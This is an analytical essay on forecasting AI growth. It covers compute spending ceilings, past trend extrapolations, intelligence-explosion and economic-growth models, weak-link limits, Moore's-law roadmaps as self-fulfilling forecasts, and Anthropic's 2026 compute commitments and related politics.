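So far lead times have lengthened about as predicted in the table, with gigawatt-scale data centres taking two years, but spending has not slowed. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget and well above even the unadjusted trend. The weak point seems to be the assumption that investors wait to see what one round of data centres earns, because they have ordered the next round before finding out. Ordering early makes a slowdown from lead times less likely in the near term, but it means investors would learn of a mistake only after paying for several rounds.

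### If funding levels off after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates how much growth would slow if funding stopped rising. It compares the systems that train frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The 2024 generation of models used about 100,000 H100s, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Raw computing speed therefore rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

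Most of that growth comes from higher spending. A 2024 system cost $4–5 billion and the Abilene site would cost $22–28 billion, so costs were rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. If funding stayed flat after 2028, training systems would get faster only through better price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year. They would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

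A commenter on the post objected that falling profit margins on chips would reduce the slowdown, and analysed growth in terms of supply instead of spending. Training compute depends on computing speed per square millimetre of chip, the area of chips produced, and the share of those chips that one run uses. In the long run, the commenter expected hardware to improve 1.2-fold a year and production to grow 1.3-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold. Nesov replied that removing all avoidable margins would save at most 2.8 years, since margins can fall only once.

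His assumption of flat funding is stricter than the share argument requires. If spending grows with the economy at 5% a year and chip performance per dollar improves 45% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 18 years. The commenter's rates give 17. All three estimates are about three times as long as the six years the first increase would take, so the predicted slowdown is less sensitive to these assumptions than the exact date of 2050.

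### The 2018 trend that was due to overtake GDP

Forecasters have made this argument about AI before. OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee that he expected this growth to continue for five more years.

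Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute used for the largest AI experiments. The largest so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which is about the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The trend would reach that limit in five to six years. A private company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A thousandfold improvement from specialised chips would add only three or four years. The trend could last much more than a decade only if the economy grew at least tenfold a year.

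AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* later argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, then each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Both points count against reading the trend, as many people had, as a sign that very capable AI was near.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise with later prices. On the trend line, training one model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than the whole of US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, training would still cost more than US GDP by May 2027. The CSET report also projected that, on the same trend, one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by the end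 of 2025. Even a tenfold error in the number of chips would delay this by only a year.

By then the trend had already broken. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days of compute in 2017 (one petaFLOPS-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. The post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years.

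Growth then resumed at a lower rate, about fivefold a year. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If the 2018 trend had continued, a run would have reached that size in about September 2022, and the largest run by the time Grok 4 came out would have used about 900 times as many operations as Grok 4 did.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but it ended before spending reached its ceiling. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, a tiny fraction of what a large technology company could have spent. Lohn and Musser suspected that the main obstacle was technical, since splitting a model across thousands of chips causes congestion in the communication between them. Calculating when spending would reach its ceiling gives only the latest date by which a trend must slow, and other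 causes can slow it sooner.

This view was also a poor guide to what came next. The CSET report correctly predicted that growth would slow rather than end abruptly. But it advised governments to prioritize talent over computing power, because future progress would come far more from better algorithms and hardware than from huge increases in compute. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

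In one respect, AI spending has less room to grow now than it did in 2018. At that time, the cost of the largest experiment could rise 20,000-fold before reaching 1% of US GDP, which left room for the trend to slow, recover and run for years. Total AI capex is already near 1% of world output, so its share can grow at most 100-fold.

### If AI makes the economy grow faster

The ceiling limits AI's share of the economy, not the amount spent, so if AI makes the economy grow faster, spending can keep rising after the share has stopped. The formula shows how much extra growth this would take. The table keeps the other numbers from the worked example: capex growth of 70%, a 10% ceiling and price-performance gains of 30%.

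| World output growth per year | Years until capex reaches 10% of output | Growth in compute bought afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 1.37× |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.43× |
| 20% | 6.6 | 1.56× |
| 30% | 8.6 | 1.69× |
| 70% | Never | 2.21× (no slowdown) |

Doubling the world's growth rate to 10% barely changes the result. Growth of 30% a year, far beyond anything the world economy has experienced, would delay the ceiling by almost four years and make the slowdown milder. Only growth of 70% a year would prevent it. If AI raises economic growth only after its share has stopped rising, compute growth slows first and picks up later.

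Growth could still speed up, and a model that fixes output growth in advance excludes that possibility. Fernald and Jones, who expected US growth to slow, noted that machines able to replace workers could raise it instead. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) allows for this. In it, compute leads to more capable AI, AI automates work, and the higher output can pay for more compute, although expanding quickly carries extra costs. The size of the economy and its investment in AI are therefore both results of the model.

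*GATE* also implies that the world should immediately invest $25 trillion in AI, over a fifth of world output. Epoch AI itself called that prediction dubious when it presented its lead-time model. Investors don't know the returns in advance, and *GATE* does not explicitly model the years it takes to build data centres and chip factories.

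## The view that growth will speed up

Human researchers did nearly all the work behind AI's past trends, and the money for it came from an economy that AI had barely affected. People who expect growth to speed up think both are about to change, which would make extrapolations from past trends too low. They point to three feedback loops: AI can improve its own algorithms, it can help design and build chips and factories, and it can raise the income that pays for more AI.

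### What today's abilities leave out

A forecast based on what AI can do now leaves out what AI will learn to do later. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, three of the most important uses of AI by 2025.

Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made this mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that AI can affect 20% of tasks, that 23% of those are worth automating, and that automating them raises productivity by about 18%. The product of these numbers is about 0.8%, close to his estimate. But the first two numbers apply to the AI of the early 2020s. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and all of them were worth automating, the same formula would give almost 11%.

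Even that would be a one-off gain. For growth to keep speeding up, the gains have to feed back into AI.

### AI improves its own algorithms

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat AI that designs better AI software as the classic case of an intelligence explosion. Better AI software helps design still better software, and according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this loop gets stronger as AI takes over more research tasks, because each advance then speeds up more of the work on the next one.

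Whether progress accelerates depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling effort doubles progress when λ = 1, but has a smaller effect when λ is below 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises.

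While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it all on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

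| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years for 5 doublings | Years for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 13% shorter | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 15% longer | 6.7 | 20.2 |

Only the gap between λ and β matters for these times. (λ = 1.2 and β = 1 would also make each doubling 13% shorter, but the model doesn't allow λ above 1, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double progress.)

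In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Nobody expects AI to become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop applying before then. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth requires the time per turn of the loop to shrink towards zero. If a new model always takes at least three months to train and test, there can be at most four generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, but A would never become infinite.

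Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion of AI labour more than one of intelligence, because it includes how many AI researchers a company can run but not how much smarter they might become.

### Whether the returns are high enough

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated it in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they used published papers to measure research effort, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large.

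They also used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, and its staff at 0.85. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew at 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth was 0.96. That is too close to 1 to be conclusive, and it may be an underestimate, because OpenAI also benefited from academic research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly.

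Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that a single ratio combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

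For progress to accelerate, the returns on both efficiency and capability have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. Progress accelerates in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves fastest, but in none of the fifth where it improves slowest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

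An acceleration could be large even if it were brief. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson that one year would most likely bring three years' worth of AI progress, and possibly as much as ten years' worth. If each year's worth of progress tripled efficiency, three years' worth would let the chips that run 10 million digital workers run 270 million.

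METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, is good evidence that the loop has started. But a loop with a ratio below 1 also speeds up research at first, so the finding doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating.

### Chips and factories

AI companies already use the revenue from their chips to buy more chips. AI could strengthen that loop by helping to design chips and plan new factories. 80,000 Hours considers this loop better supported than the one in algorithms, partly because AI companies' revenue has recently grown slightly faster than their compute.

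The history of chips is encouraging too. Investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose about a million-fold. On average, computing power rose 27-fold for each doubling of investment. (80,000 Hours puts the gain at fivefold, apparently because it mistook nearly five doublings for a factor of five.) These returns came from decades of making transistors smaller, though, and future investment might achieve far less.

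This loop is also much slower than the one in algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so AI-designed chips could improve quickly while the number of chips grew slowly. And as long as the economy grows at its usual pace, the companies still need a rising share of its output to pay for the expansion, so they face the same limit as before.

AI that could only do computer work would eventually run out of valuable tasks, and another chip would then earn less than it cost. Robots would delay that point by letting AI do physical work, including building more factories and robots. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots.

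### Income that pays for more AI

Investment can buy more machines but not more people. Doubling the machines while keeping the same workers produces less than twice the output. Doubling both produces about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. If AI and robots could do every job, companies could buy workers as they buy machines, and the whole economy could grow by reinvesting its output:

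growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out.

Suppose the economy reinvests a quarter of its output and 10% of its capital wears out each year. To grow 30% a year, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.60 of output a year (0.25 × 1.60 − 0.10 = 0.30). In rich countries today, it produces roughly 30 cents. A $10,000 robot would meet that $1.60 rate if it did $16,000 of work a year, ignoring the cost of any other equipment it needed. This helps explain an Epoch AI result cited by 80,000 Hours, in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 lead to growth of 30% a year.

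A constant 30% growth rate would be extremely fast, but for growth to accelerate, AI also has to produce new ideas, which make all the existing workers and machines more productive. Doubling the workers and machines then more than doubles output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) trace this argument to a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which found that AI workers could take advantage of these increasing returns because their number can grow so fast.

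The historical case for faster growth draws on a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, which Ord describes. It found that over the last million years, economic growth was roughly proportional to the size of the population. More people had more ideas, and the resulting growth supported more people. 80,000 Hours says growth stopped accelerating because population stopped keeping up with output in the last century. AI workers could make growth accelerate again by doing the work of a larger population.

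Epoch AI's *GATE* model quantifies the feedback loop between AI and income. Potlogea and Ho found that, with the default settings, the simulated economy grows more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do roughly 50–70% of tasks.

Growth that fast might not keep compute on trend, because in the earlier example 20% growth delayed when AI's share hit its ceiling by less than two years.

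The model's timing is also doubtful. It predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, which is even harder to believe. That figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating all their work even slightly sooner is worth an enormous investment.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the result more realistic. It barely changed when they assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. When they added uncertainty about how many tasks AI could ever automate, the first year's investment fell from 24% of world output to 15%, still more than ten times what the world actually spends. They couldn't identify the main reason for the difference, but took the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

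That seems generous to the model. Investors may well be too cautious, but an error this large suggests that *GATE* leaves out something important, and the missing factor might also slow the growth the model predicts. The problem may be its assumption that AI workers can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. It may also be the assumption that a single planner chooses all investment for everyone's benefit. In his review of the model for Epoch AI, Ben Golub notes that the people who actually control research spending don't take account of its benefits and harms to others.

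Some forecasters expect a break from normal growth without relying on such a model. On an Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman extended existing AI trends and forecast economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. They expected the fivefold growth in training compute to slow over that period. Edelman said her forecasting method no longer worked by the time it reached 2040.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

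Many economists doubt that growth will accelerate this much, because a few tasks that AI can't do could hold back all the others. Jones calls these tasks weak links. The idea is closely related to Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four musicians and as much time as it did 200 years ago, while factories make far more per worker. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on services like concerts and care, and overall growth slows towards the pace of growth in those services.

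Suppose AI does half of all tasks for free, and making anything requires every task in fixed proportions. The people who did those tasks can move to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each remaining task and so doubles output. After that, better AI doesn't raise output until it can do more tasks.

The limit is looser if extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli derives it for research, but the same formula applies to any work that combines tasks in this way. With unlimited AI labour, output can reach at most

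(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people could produce alone, where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily tasks replace each other. At σ = 0 they can't replace each other at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for research, and *GATE*'s default setting for the whole economy is almost the same.

| Tasks AI can do | Highest possible output, σ = 0 | Highest possible output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
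| 30% | 1.4× | 2.5× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

Weak links limit how far output can rise, but output could still grow quickly before reaching that limit. A 2.5-fold rise over five years would mean growth of 20% a year. Growth can last only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, and the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely for tasks that AI has yet to automate.

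This is why economists using similar models disagree. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several of these models. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) found that automating research could in principle make growth explode, but sectors that are hard to improve would limit it. In newer work, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also expect weak links to slow growth. In a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors, growth can explode despite weak links if automation advances quickly enough.

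*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds explosive growth even when tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. In its model, AI uses data about one task to learn related tasks, and those data never wear out. If all tasks are connected in this way, AI eventually automates every one of them. The weak links disappear because the model assumes that no task is permanently impossible for AI.

William Nordhaus proposed ways to test this view against economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers could replace other inputs well enough for growth to explode, there should be earlier signs, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that an explosion was not near.

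Nordhaus's data come from before the AI boom, so they are limited evidence of what today's systems could do. AI's rising share of investment fits the predicted pattern better than anything in his data, but no large effect on total output has appeared yet. According to 80,000 Hours, financial markets don't seem to expect one.

### Experiments need compute

AI research has a weak link of its own. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes compute, however many AI researchers a company runs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, and use that share to model research effort as

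R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is compute for experiments and L is labour. If AI multiplies the labour but compute stays the same, an eightfold increase in AI researchers only doubles research effort. Progress then accelerates only if λ is more than three times β. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fail this test.

Tadepalli's model doesn't include compute for experiments. The same correction would cut its efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.36, and even the top of the interval would fall from 2.52 to 0.84.

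The correction could be too harsh, since better researchers might learn more from experiments that use less compute. It could also be too mild if experiments and labour are poorer replacements for each other than the formula assumes, in which case adding AI researchers would eventually achieve nothing. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to find out how much compute matters. That would be more useful than another estimate from the same historical data, although tests at the scale of the largest models would be very expensive.

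A loop that is too weak to cause an explosion can still make progress permanently faster, provided compute keeps growing. Suppose AI does all the research, and its workforce grows with both software efficiency and the number of chips. If compute grows at a continuous rate k and efficiency at a rate a, Ho and Whitfill's formula implies that research effort grows at k + a/3. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at the rate that satisfies

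a = (λ/β) × (k + a/3).

If compute grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending on it did, their ratio of 0.96 would imply that efficiency improves about sixfold a year instead of threefold. But if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as in the worked example after AI's share stops rising, efficiency would improve 1.6-fold. On these numbers, automating research would make efficiency double about 1.7 times as often while compute grows quickly, but it couldn't make up for a sharp slowdown in compute growth.

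### Institutions that set the pace

Even if AI became extremely capable, companies and governments might take a long time to make use of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. The "missing quadrant" is their own position, which takes both seriously and which they think too few people hold.

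They use medicine as an example. AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety. They don't regard the length of trials as fixed, and ask whether simulated testing or different rules could shorten it. Their view is hard to turn into a growth rate because it depends on reforms that may not happen. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed the economy.

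Slow institutions are a much better argument against explosive economic growth than against rapid progress in algorithms. A hospital needs time to replace its procedures, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI will speed up its own development this way. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

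That result, published in 2026, is a serious problem for the assumption that AI will soon do all AI research. It is less of a problem for a partial speed-up, because AI can write code and run experiments while people choose the questions. If the gap persists, those people will limit the pace of AI progress, and how much faster it can get will depend on how much of their work is really open-ended.

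## The view that forecasts and reactions change the trends themselves

On this view, AI has no fixed trend to extend, because investors, companies and governments act on forecasts and so change the trend. This effect of a forecast, or of belief in it, on the thing forecast is called reflexivity. When AI was small, a mistaken trend line could cost a few companies some money. Now companies commit hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect growth, and politicians campaign against the results.

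### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions can change how people behave, whereas they have no effect on when Halley's comet returns. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with an invented bank run in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it isn't, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy narrowly, as a belief that is false at first but causes the behaviour that makes it true. By this definition, a forecast of fast AI growth is self-fulfilling only if growth would have been slower without it. Merton also warned that the false prophet can point to events as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

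Economists met a related problem in the 1970s. Their statistical models showed that output was higher when inflation was higher, and some concluded that permanently higher inflation would buy permanently higher output. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why it wouldn't. In his example, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general inflation for stronger demand for its own goods:

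output = normal output + c × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose output is measured in percent, c is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. A year of 4% inflation then brings output 1% above normal, and a statistician who studies many such years finds a dependable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government relies on that relationship and aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

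According to the Lucas critique, statistical relationships in an economy reflect people's decisions, which depend partly on their expectations. When a change of policy changes those expectations, the relationships change too. The link between AI revenue and AI investment could change in a similar way. Investors formed their habits when a failed AI project would have hurt only a few companies. They may apply stricter rules once a failure could cause a recession.

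Lucas thought short-term forecasts could still be accurate despite this. Forecasters of his day stayed accurate by correcting for their latest errors and ignoring old data, much as AI forecasters now start their trend lines in 2024. He pointed out that this method can work well for a few quarters while leaving unlimited uncertainty about the long run. Accurate forecasts of AI progress for the end of 2025 are therefore weak evidence that the same methods will be accurate for 2030.

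*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in machine learning. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain its model on the new data, but those data reflect the old model's effects. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes it helps to cause. It proves that repeated retraining reaches such a model if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to predictions; otherwise, retraining may never settle.

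### A forecast that confirms itself

A single equation captures most of this. Let the forecast be the growth in AI spending that people expect next year, in percent, and suppose that

outcome = a + b × forecast.

Here a is the growth that would happen if people expected none, and b is how many points of growth each point of the forecast adds. A forecast confirms itself if it equals the outcome:

forecast = a + b × forecast

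forecast = a / (1 − b).

With a = 20 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 40% comes true, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A forecast of 30% would produce growth of 35%. If forecasters then predicted 35%, growth would be 37.5%, and further corrections would bring them toward 40%. Half of that 40% growth happens only because people expect growth, but no one could tell this from the forecasters' perfect record.

Now suppose forecasters become slightly too optimistic and always predict one point more than happens. The table shows where forecasts and outcomes settle, compared with the self-confirming rate.

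| b | Self-confirming growth (a = 20) | Change in forecast | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200% | +10 points | +9 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | +2 points | +1 point |
| 0 | 20% | +1 point | None |
| −0.5 | 13.3% | +0.67 points | −0.33 points |

If b is 0.9, one point of unjustified optimism adds nine points of growth, and the forecasts still look almost exactly right. If b is negative, perhaps because high forecasts provoke opposition, the reaction damps the optimism. If b is above 1, growth exceeds every positive forecast until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of money, stops it. If b is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

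Reactions can also arrive late. Suppose b is 0.5 at first, but after a few years voters and regulators take off 0.3 points of growth for every point forecast. The total effect falls to 0.2, and self-confirming growth drops from 40% to 25%. Until then the 40% trend would have looked perfectly solid. (All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a good estimate of b for AI.)

The coin-toss example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper has the same form. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each ten points added to the forecast add two points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, because it makes the coin land heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which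 reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that a self-confirming model can be far from the one with the lowest error. Scoring forecasters on accuracy, the usual safeguard against hype, would therefore still give very influential forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

### How Moore's law became a plan

The best-documented case of a forecast turning into a plan comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. Mollick (2006) shows that "Moore's law" was several laws in succession. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to about two years, and the density of memory chips then doubled about every 26 months. His chart also looked smoother than the actual history because he plotted only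 chips close to the limit of what factories could make, which left a gap between 1965 and 1968.

At first the forecast seems to have had little influence. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it" in 1975. Mollick credits much of the later steady pace to Japanese competition. In one generation of memory chips, American companies tried to introduce the next generation's techniques early, ran into delays, and reached the market almost two years after their Japanese rivals. By then prices had fallen. A company could lose money by moving either faster or slower than the industry.

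In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that the forecast played a larger role from the start. In his account, Moore designed it as a tool to drive innovation and sell chips, and promoted it because Intel relied on other companies to develop materials and equipment. The two accounts are compatible, since Moore could have promoted his forecast long before other companies planned around it.

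By the 1990s chipmakers were certainly planning around Moore's law. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas to write a 15-year roadmap for chip technology, with Moore as general chair. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that many organisations used it to set their development plans and rank their investments. When the group updated the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that complexity could keep growing fourfold every three years. The organisers still assumed that it would for another 15 years, because the participants couldn't agree on how it would slow.

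A shared schedule is valuable because a chipmaker can't use a new manufacturing process until many suppliers have their parts of it ready. A supplier that believes in the date has a reason to invest in meeting it.

New chip manufacturing processes had been arriving about every three years, according to Flamm (2009) in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers that led the roadmap process, set out to cut this to two. The 1994 roadmap still showed three-year intervals, but the next process arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year pace. The quality-adjusted price of the main type of memory chip fell 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 53% a year from 1995 to 1999. For microprocessors, the annual decline rose from 40% to 62%.

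Flamm also attributes part of the speed-up to stronger global competition, so the roadmap doesn't explain all of it. The industry moved faster than the 1994 roadmap predicted, so the forecast didn't simply fulfil itself. Companies seem to have treated the published schedule as a minimum pace. Later, repeated calls to slow the two-year cycle and improve profits failed because no company wanted to slow down when its rivals might not.

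IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two explanations of the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the trend comes from the materials themselves, so people could do little to speed it up or slow it down. Brock compares it to a law passed by Congress and says the industry's leading institutions agreed to keep it because it helped them coordinate. The change from three years to two supports Brock's view of the pace of progress, although no agreement could remove the physical limits on chips. The international roadmap ended in 2015, and *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (2025) describes the years of disjointed efforts that followed.

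### Projections that commit companies to growth

AI companies have no common roadmap, but their projections help them raise money and reserve chips. In August 2026, Gizmodo's *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue of Basically the Entire US GDP* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic expected revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, compared with a run rate of $47 billion. That would mean roughly doubling every year, much slower than its past growth. Anthropic also planned to tell investors that its potential market was over $30 trillion, a figure that counts all spending in that market and is not a forecast of Anthropic's revenue.

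Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are more concrete. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the company has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this no matter how little its customers use. The cloud commitments alone are 44 times the roughly $10.8 billion of future services that its customers had contracted for in June, and many of those customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice.

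Anthropic says in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the commitments, but it also expects revenue growth to slow.

These contracts are good evidence that expectations now help determine how much compute exists. A data centre built for customers who never arrive still counts towards measured computing capacity. Over the next few years, expectations should therefore affect compute more than revenue, which also depends on whether customers find the models worth paying for. The compute trend could continue unchanged for some time after the forecasts behind it proved wrong.

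The idea that projections have made AI grow faster than it otherwise would is still conjecture. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times what it was a year earlier, and investors might have funded such growth without seeing any projection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Most of that money can't have paid for past growth, although having it may have persuaded suppliers to sign long contracts.

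Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If every developer believes this about the others, each has a reason to automate its research as fast as possible. The belief could speed up research even if it began as a guess, much as the fear of falling behind kept chipmakers on a two-year cycle.

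### Voters, courts and neighbours

Expectations of rapid growth also create opponents. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties in the November 2026 US elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the publication Transformer, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the results made strong AI legislation much more likely.

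Some opponents of AI companies cite the companies' own forecasts in lawsuits. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models. The suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal. Other plaintiffs oppose a slowdown. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

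The second lawsuit shows how AI differs from the chip industry. Flamm notes that a US law from the 1980s gave research consortia such as SEMATECH limited protection from antitrust cases, so chipmakers could safely agree on a schedule. AI companies have no such protection if they agree to slow down, and Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

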